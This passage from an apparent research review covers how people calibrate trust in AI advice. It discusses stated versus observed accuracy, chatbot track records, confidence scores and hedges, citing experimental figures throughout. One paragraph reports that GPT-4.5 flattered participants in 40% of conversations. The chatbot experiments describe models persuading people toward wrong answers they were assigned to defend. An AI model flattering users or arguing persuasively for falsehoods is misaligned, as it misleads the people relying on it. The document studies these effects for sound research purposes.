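*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. The stated accuracy rate was 60% or 90%, the observed rate was 55% or 95%, and the confidence scores were all low or all high. The table gives, in standard deviations, the effect of each higher value in the second half of the experiment.

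| | Switching to the model's answer | Belief that its predictions were right | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.10 (not clearly above zero) |
| Confidence score | no clear effect | 0.56 | no clear effect |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did, four times that of stated accuracy. The two observed rates were 40 percentage points apart and the two stated rates 30, but that hardly explains the difference in effect. As in the 2019 experiments, a high stated rate raised switching only if participants had also seen the model perform well. Confidence scores changed what people believed about the predictions but did not reliably change whether they followed them.

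People reacted to the track record more strongly than 20 cases can justify. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right. If all we know is that a model got 16 out of 20 right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the first 20 cases were a poor guide to the next 20. Every group saw the same predictions in the second half, and 80% of them were right, compared with 63% of people's own first answers. Those who had seen the model score 55% in the first half drew a sensible conclusion from too little evidence, and so turned down advice that was much better than their own judgement.

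### When people understand the figure and still ignore it

Perhaps stated rates have little effect because people find percentages hard to interpret. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. One group saw only an AI system's recommendations. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure and was told that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or French train timetables.

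Neither the figure nor the comparisons detectably changed how much people relied on the system. Participants got 54% of their final decisions right without the figure, 55% with it, and 48% with a comparison. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

People who knew the subject of their comparison well felt they understood the system better, but they did not use it any better. Several people who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was already clear enough. In a follow-up, 248 people worked with all three comparisons in turn. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, yet relied on the system equally with each comparison.

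Telling people that a model was 75% accurate had no effect, which agrees with the speed-dating results, where a stated accuracy of 70% had hardly any. People may already assume that a computer model is right about that often, in which case only a much higher figure would be news to them.

He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own skill. In a pilot, 20 people judged the applications without any advice and got 43% right (68% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones). Someone who believes they can spot a bad borrower 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so this remains a guess, but the speed-dating data support it. After the feedback screen, people tended to trust the model more if it had beaten their own score, unless it had done much worse than its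 stated rate. Participants probably lacked a figure for their own accuracy to compare with the model's.

### Chatbots that were always right, half right or always wrong

A chatbot can argue for its answer, and people may give its arguments more weight than its record of accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's record over a series of conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, which were hard enough that people did no better than chance. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

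The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many participants the chatbot persuaded in the fifth conversation.

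| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: correct answers shown | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: correct answers not shown | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: correct answers shown | 90% | 55% | not tested |

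The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a final question that the participant felt unsure about. The chatbot's record clearly affected how persuasive it was when participants received feedback. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

Experiment 3, the hardest test, randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. On the final question, which students had already answered correctly and with great confidence, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, chatbots with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of the right answer, compared with 21% for chatbots that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

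The 67% is over-reliance, and the chatbot's good record caused much of it. Feedback taught people how far to trust the chatbot in general, which protected them from the bad chatbot but exposed them to the good one's rare mistake. It did not help them judge each argument. In Experiment 1, the chatbot persuaded 76% of people on the final question when it defended the truth and 82% when it defended a falsehood, with no detectable difference between the two rates.

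Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the chatbot's answer, with no conversation. These messages persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the chatbot's track record had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a chatbot that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Participants seem to have learned simply whether to believe the chatbot, while conversation made it more persuasive regardless of its record.

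People resisted false arguments better when they were already sure of the truth. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that chatbots did about 17 points better arguing for true answers than for false ones when the listener had been 90% confident, but only about one point better when the listener had been 50% confident. Confidence is an unreliable defence, though, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

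### Why reliance started high and fell only after errors

Participants relied on chatbots before seeing how accurate they were. In Experiment 4, the chatbot persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, which left little room for a good record to raise reliance. After four right answers, the share was 90%, not a significant increase. A comparison that accounts for how often the chatbot was defending the truth shows a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may increase reliance somewhat. In Experiment 1, reliance fell steadily as participants learned of the chatbot's errors. Between the first and fourth conversations, persuasion dropped from 77% to 54% for the chatbot that was right half the time and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong.

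Without feedback, people still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 53% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right one. But those who had resisted its false claims trusted it just as much on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude, without someone else confirming the error, that the chatbot was unreliable.

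The experiment also kept participants from judging the chatbot by how often it agreed with what they knew, which people might do in everyday life. Participants were wrong on exactly half of the first four questions, and the chatbot disagreed with them on half. A person who asks about their own field might be better able to judge a chatbot's accuracy.

After four confirmed errors in a row, participants in Experiment 1 rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% then adopted its answer to a question they felt unsure about. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the chatbot influenced fewer people than the 61% who switched. Still, the result contrasts with Dietvorst's finding that people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err. A chatbot can explain its answer, and a fluent explanation may persuade people despite the earlier errors.

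Commercial chatbots are right at least some of the time, and rarer errors are harder to learn from. If a system is right 90% of the time, about two in three users will see no error in its first four answers, even if they find out the correct answer each time. Participants also earned nothing for being right, so people with more at stake might be more careful.

### Human advisers with the same record

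In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. Across all five conversations, participants' final answers matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when the adviser was a person.

A good record helped only the AI. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a half-right one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, and the difference between those two figures was not significant. Participants thought human and AI advisers with perfect records had made errors about equally often, but a perfect record improved only the AI's reliability rating, which was 5.4 out of 7 after a perfect record and 4.3 after a half-right one.

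The likely reason is that the human advisers were ordinary people defending answers they had been given. Even when the answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One argued that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Feedback showed that such an adviser had been right, but the explanation gave little reason to expect the adviser to be right again. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about doctors or accountants, who can explain why they are right.

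Human advisers, whose arguments were weaker, persuaded 65% of people when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that people are better at seeing through human advisers, but it gives no reason to think that skilful argument makes an AI's errors easier to spot.

### Describing a weakness instead of giving a rate

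When users cannot see a system's errors, a designer might describe its weaknesses in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 British adults and an AI that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma. Participants rated 15 of its predictions. For each one, they saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

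Beforehand, one group saw no examples of predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of skin could greatly change the prediction.

People who learned about the limitation trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, at about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. The disclosure may not have caused this difference, because the first group also saw examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example but did not learn about the limitation. Their average was about 71, which is not significantly different from 73. Ventura and colleagues did not ask participants to make a diagnosis, so the results do not show whether anyone would have relied on the AI more.

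Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is what we would expect from the chatbot experiments, since participants never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues note that the set of cases people saw influenced calibration much more than the introduction did, and suggest that people picked up on the quality of the predictions. But part of this influence may come from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's cases. If everyone rates their trust at about 70 while the AI's performance differs from set to set, the distance will differ too, even if nobody noticed how good the predictions were.

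The disclosure also gave participants little to act on. They learned that small changes to a photograph could matter, but not how often they did or which of the 15 predictions they affected.

### How one overall rate can mislead

An accurate overall rate can be badly wrong for a particular question. Suppose an AI system answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, while a person working alone would get 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right.

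| | Questions | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Hard | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 84 |

The company can truthfully advertise 84%, but a user who believes this figure will expect the AI to be right on a hard question more than twice as often as it is. If the person takes the AI's answers to the easy questions (76 right) and relies on their own judgement for the hard ones (12 right), they will get 88 right. The overall rates don't show this benefit. The person and the AI both score 84, so it seems to make no difference which of them answers.

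This works even though the person doesn't know which answers are wrong. They accept 76 of the AI's 84 right answers (90%) and 4 of its 16 wrong ones (25%). A constant label, such as a single rate printed beside every answer, can't produce that difference, but separate rates for each type of question can if the errors are concentrated in some types.

The overall accuracy rate also depends on the mix of questions in the test. If 20 of a user's 100 questions are easy and 80 are hard, the same system will get 19 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones right, for a total of 51. People often ask AI questions they can't answer themselves, so their mix may well differ from the test's, although questions that are hard for a person are not always hard for an AI.

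### What a useful record would include

None of the experiments above gave people separate accuracy rates for different types of question, so the case for giving them rests on this arithmetic and on what went wrong with simpler records.

A useful accuracy record would first name the task, because a rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for another. The speed-dating models, for example, had true success rates of 60% to 95% on the earlier data but made identical predictions on the cases that people judged.

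The disclosure would then give separate accuracy rates by difficulty, defined by features that users can recognise before they know the answer. For example, it could list "Tax returns with income from abroad: 40%" rather than "Hard questions: 40%", which is useless to someone who can't tell whether their question is hard. Better still, the system could identify the type of question itself and show only the rate that applies.

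Each accuracy rate needs to be based on enough test questions. If an AI answers 8 of 20 questions correctly, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, which is too wide a range to establish whether it is worse than a person who gets 60%. Splitting a test into many narrow categories leaves fewer questions in each, so designers have to choose between a precise rate for a broad category and a rough one for a narrow category.

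The record would show each accuracy rate beside the rate for people working without help. In the loan experiment, unaided people scored 43%, and a reader who didn't know that would probably find 75% unimpressive. An average may not persuade users who consider themselves better than average, so a product could also let them try some questions, then show their score next to the AI's. People take accuracy more seriously when they observe it themselves, but a user will only have patience for a few questions, so this should not replace the larger test.

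Finally, the record should include a date and a model version. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues had finished their experiments, so they had to use GPT-5 for the last one. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, compared with 8% for GPT-5. When assigned a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted the truth, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. These differences are in how the models argue, not in how often they are right, but they show how much can change under the same product name.

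For a tax assistant with the success rates in the table, such a record could be short: "Version 4.1, tested in October 2026 on 2,000 tax returns. Income from one employer: 95% right (people without help: 90%). Income from abroad: 40% right (people without help: 60%)."

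## Confidence scores beside each answer

A confidence score is the AI's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right, given as a figure or category such as "90%" or "high confidence". A success rate for a type of question is the same for every answer of that type, but confidence scores can differ between a right and a wrong answer to similar questions.

Scores are calibrated if each one matches how often answers with that score are right. For example, nine in ten answers with a score of 90% should be right.

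### What calibrated scores add to a success rate

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence score of 90%, and 45 of these are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 60%, and 30 of these are right. Overall, the AI is right 75% of the time. A user working alone would be right 70% of the time on each group of questions.

| What the user does | Right among the 50 scored 90% | Right among the 50 scored 60% | Total |
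|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Never follows the AI | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Follows only the answers scored 90% | 45 | 35 | 80 |

A user who knew only the AI's overall accuracy rate would do best to always follow the AI. A user who also sees the scores can get five more answers right than that. By following the AI only when its score is high, this user accepts 45 of its 75 right answers (60%) and 5 of its 25 wrong ones (20%).

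If the AI gives all 100 answers a score of 90%, the gain disappears. A user who believes the scores follows every answer and gets 75 right, while a user who doubts them can't tell the two groups of answers apart. A score of 75% on every answer would be just as useless, despite being perfectly calibrated.

Scores therefore also need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common measure of it, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The measure is 0.5 when scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. In the example it is 0.7, counting ties as half.

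Scores can also separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones but be badly calibrated. If the AI gave the two groups scores of 99% and 85%, a user who took them literally would follow every answer and get 75 right, while a user who had learned that answers scored 85% are right only 60% of the time would get 80 right.

How much the scores help also depends on the user's own accuracy. Someone who is right only half the time without the AI should follow even the answers scored 60%, and someone who is right 95% of the time should ignore the AI altogether. In this example, scores improve decisions only for people whose own accuracy is between 60% and 90%.

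### Where the scores come from

A program usually sorts images into categories by calculating a probability for each category. A language model writes free text, so developers have to construct a score for the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the methods into three kinds.

One kind of confidence score uses word probabilities. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating a probability for each candidate. A developer can average these probabilities over the answer or display them word by word. But the probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. If "large" and "big" would fit a sentence equally well, each might have a probability of about 50% even though the fact is not in doubt.

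Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the quality of the estimates varies. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random, despite their reasonable accuracy. Larger models and longer reasoning generally produced better estimates, but newer models were not always an improvement.

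*ConfidenceBench* grades models by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example above, the two-level confidence scores give a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.188 for stating 75% on every answer and 0.21 for stating 90% on every answer. The measure penalises both overconfidence and confidence scores that never vary.

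The last method is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten agree, the score is 80%. This takes more computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would still score 100%.

Developers can correct scores that are too high or too low by testing the system and rescaling them, for example by displaying 60% wherever the raw score is 85%. Li and Steyvers point out that this improves only calibration. Making scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones usually requires changing the model or its training.

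### Better trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of well-calibrated scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw how confident the AI was, in the form "right N times out of 10". Those participants switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, so the scores helped them calibrate their trust. But their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores.

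The reason was that people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The example above assumed the user was right 70% of the time on both groups of questions. Suppose instead that the user is right on 85% of the questions where the AI scores 90% and on 55% of those where it scores 60%. The user's overall accuracy is still 70%. But following the AI only when its score is high now gives 45 + 27.5 = 72.5 right answers on average, which is worse than the 75 from always following it. A low score is useful only to someone who has a better alternative, which might be their own knowledge, a reference book or an expert.

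### What people make of "85%"

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that 79% considered it important, for health questions, to know when an AI is unsure. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It appeared with one of six displays:

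- no indicator;
- a label reading high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons of sources;
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing more or less certainty.

People rated answers as only slightly more accurate when the display indicated high confidence than when it indicated low confidence (averages of 3.77 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5). The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence level shifted ratings of right and wrong answers alike, with no detectable difference in its effect. People reported slightly less trust with percentages than with plain labels or source icons, but no display differed significantly in trust from having no indicator.

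Participants then learned whether the answer was right, after which the type of display had no detectable effect on trust, while right answers earned far more trust than wrong ones (d = 1.94). Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. These averages combine right answers, which raised trust, with wrong ones, which lowered it much more. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging, and suggest that developers set scores cautiously. However, part of the larger fall probably just reversed the extra trust the high score had created.

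This experiment measures how people respond to a confidence score. It cannot show whether good scores calibrate trust, because the researchers varied confidence independently of correctness. An answer marked 85% was no more likely to be right than one marked 30%, so the scores could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment may also understate how strongly people respond, because each person saw only one score and had nothing to compare it with. The same problem may explain why Rechkemmer and Yin, who showed each participant either all high or all low scores, found no clear effect on switching.

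Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, aged 16 to 29, about what a confidence score means. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between these readings during a single interview.

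Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but the differences matter because someone who thinks that 85% of a dosage instruction is accurate will look for the faulty part, while someone who thinks the AI has already checked it may not look for errors at all. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage is vague unless the designer explains how it was calculated. A sentence such as "about 85 of every 100 answers with this score are right" would rule out some misreadings.

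### Scores that carry real information

In a 2025 paper, Li and Steyvers tested whether informative confidence scores improve decisions by varying how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They showed 110 people animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 rounds. Without the AI's help, they were right 55% of the time.

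| AI's accuracy | Probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, so the rise from 67% to 78% came from the confidence scores. The last row shows that an AI no more accurate than the participants, but with excellent scores, helped them more than an AI that was 11 points more accurate but had meaningless scores. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the less helpful AI.

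These conditions were favourable, though. A sensitivity of 0.99 is almost perfect, and at 0.76 the scores added only two points. Participants also had 100 rounds of feedback to learn what the scores meant. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI's errors coincided with people's own, but here the AI was simulated, so its errors probably did not.

Simple confidence categories can also have large effects. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. After giving a first answer to each puzzle, participants saw the AI's answer, labeled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with matching labels (high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven with mismatched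 labels. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference, but people clearly used the labels, even when they were misleading.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Real scores are more likely to be somewhat inflated than to be backwards. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this milder fault on 126 people who identified cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%.

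When the AI's confidence scores averaged 70%, which matched its accuracy, people followed wrong advice 28% of the time and rejected right advice 73% of the time. When the scores averaged 80%, people followed wrong advice 41% of the time. When they averaged 60%, people rejected right advice 83% of the time. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the average score matched the AI's accuracy, by 7.2 when it was too high and by 6.5 when it was too low. Only about a quarter of the people shown scores that were too high or too low noticed the problem.

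Telling people that an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low can also reduce their trust in its answers. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed participants the right answers during a practice phase. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were exactly as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and final accuracy did not significantly improve.

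People seem to get better at correcting for bad scores with longer experience. In a later experiment by Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026), 200 people used only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, with immediate feedback over 50 rounds. Participants started out too trusting. Li and Steyvers fitted a model to their choices and estimated that participants initially expected an AI with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time.

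| Scores | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with inflated or deflated scores as with standard ones. Those shown inflated scores accepted 62% of wrong answers at first and only 19% in the last ten rounds. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people shown them never learned to use them.

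However, the scores in this experiment were unusually informative. Someone who understood them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also learned the truth within seconds. Where users get no such feedback, the developer has to rescale the scores before displaying them.

### Marking words and reasoning steps

A single confidence score can hide the difference between well-supported and doubtful claims in a long answer. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail by giving 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. Half of the answers were right. Some participants saw no scores, and others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

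| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(The accuracy figures come from a separate statistical estimate, so they do not exactly match the other columns.)

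Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without scores. Acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, a uniform shift in the direction designers would least expect. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as safe, much as they may take an unlabelled post as true. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same shift would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points, but only because people would accept more answers from an AI that is usually right.

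The scores for reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but reduced outside checking. Link clicks fell from 56 to 32 per 100 questions and web searches from 34 to 25. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Yet people who saw these scores were less sure of their own final answers than people who saw no scores.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, perhaps partly because the scores gave people little useful information. The researchers balanced the questions for correctness and level of uncertainty, and deliberately did not select answers with good scores, since current models are often overconfident when wrong.

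The effect of marking uncertain words is also unsettled. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that highlighting them reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, and that people took longer over each answer.

### Probabilities compared with explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so users have to divide their attention between the score and the explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that its effect depended substantially on the explanation's quality.

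Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared written explanations with confidence scores. They first used Raven puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each participant solved ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was right on six of them. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and others saw it with the probability the AI assigned to each option.

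People who saw probabilities rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one for 37.5% of its errors (30 of 80), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for people who saw explanations. Each group had 20 people, and each person faced four errors. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055 across the four kinds of support compared). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, a specialised puzzle solver for the probabilities and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explanations, so the format may not have caused the difference.

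People who saw probabilities also followed fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2% for people who saw explanations. The probability group was still slightly more accurate overall, at 60.5% against about 57%, because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI had been right on 90% of the puzzles and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been more accurate by about 5 points.

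The result reversed on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The 80 participants worked with answers from ChatGPT-5, which were again right six times in ten.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

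Explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and their advantage in accuracy was statistically clear. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal argument is easier to compare with a verbal question than with a pattern of shapes. The probabilities were also less reliable than in the puzzles, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The experiments differed in the task, the AI and the quality of the scores, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most.

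Even when scores are informative, people may not use them well. For the Raven puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a simple rule: accept the AI's answer if its top probability is well above the second, and otherwise keep the participant's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, while participants who saw the same probabilities scored 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to only ten puzzles, so the gain might well be smaller on new ones.

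## Answers that say "I'm not sure", and answers that are withheld

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", instead of showing a number beside it. Researchers call this a hedge. Unlike a general disclaimer, which appears under every answer, a hedge can appear on some answers and not others, so it might help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

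The words that introduce an answer strongly affect how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

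### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 Americans who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most lay people could not answer and that search engines did not answer directly. 114 participants worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right. Everyone could search the web, and those with AI could also open the sources it linked to.

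One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". The hedges were in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
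|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Final accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. Participants may have understood the two wordings differently. When asked why the AI expressed doubt, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

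Participants without AI did best, partly because the AI was wrong so often. They also searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

Kim and colleagues also analysed the AI's right and wrong answers separately. Because each question had only two possible answers, their accuracy figures show how often people agreed with the AI in each case. The last column gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory, calculated here from those rates to show how well people told right AI answers from wrong ones.

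| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

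A first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and with right answers by 3. Even so, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed, because a fall from 92% to 89% is a larger shift on that measure than a 3-point fall in the middle of the scale. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones, and d′ fell. Within each group, the hedge therefore lowered agreement roughly uniformly. Any other result was unlikely, because the researchers placed hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

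People who saw hedges on some answers were better than people who saw none at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when an answer had no hedge. The hedges probably made them more careful and led some of them to check more. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This explanation is tentative because the rates come from separate statistical estimates with wide margins of error.

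Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite this experiment as evidence that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true only when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on the others, not a significant difference, but the group's overall accuracy was 9 points higher than that of the group that saw no hedges.

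As with any warning, the benefit depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the table, a first-person hedge raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%.

### What the model's text leaves out

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared when an answer was likely to be wrong. Language models have some information about how likely that is, but their ordinary answers convey it poorly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap with GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

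For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not this number, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across the two main experiments, 301 people judged 40 answers each.

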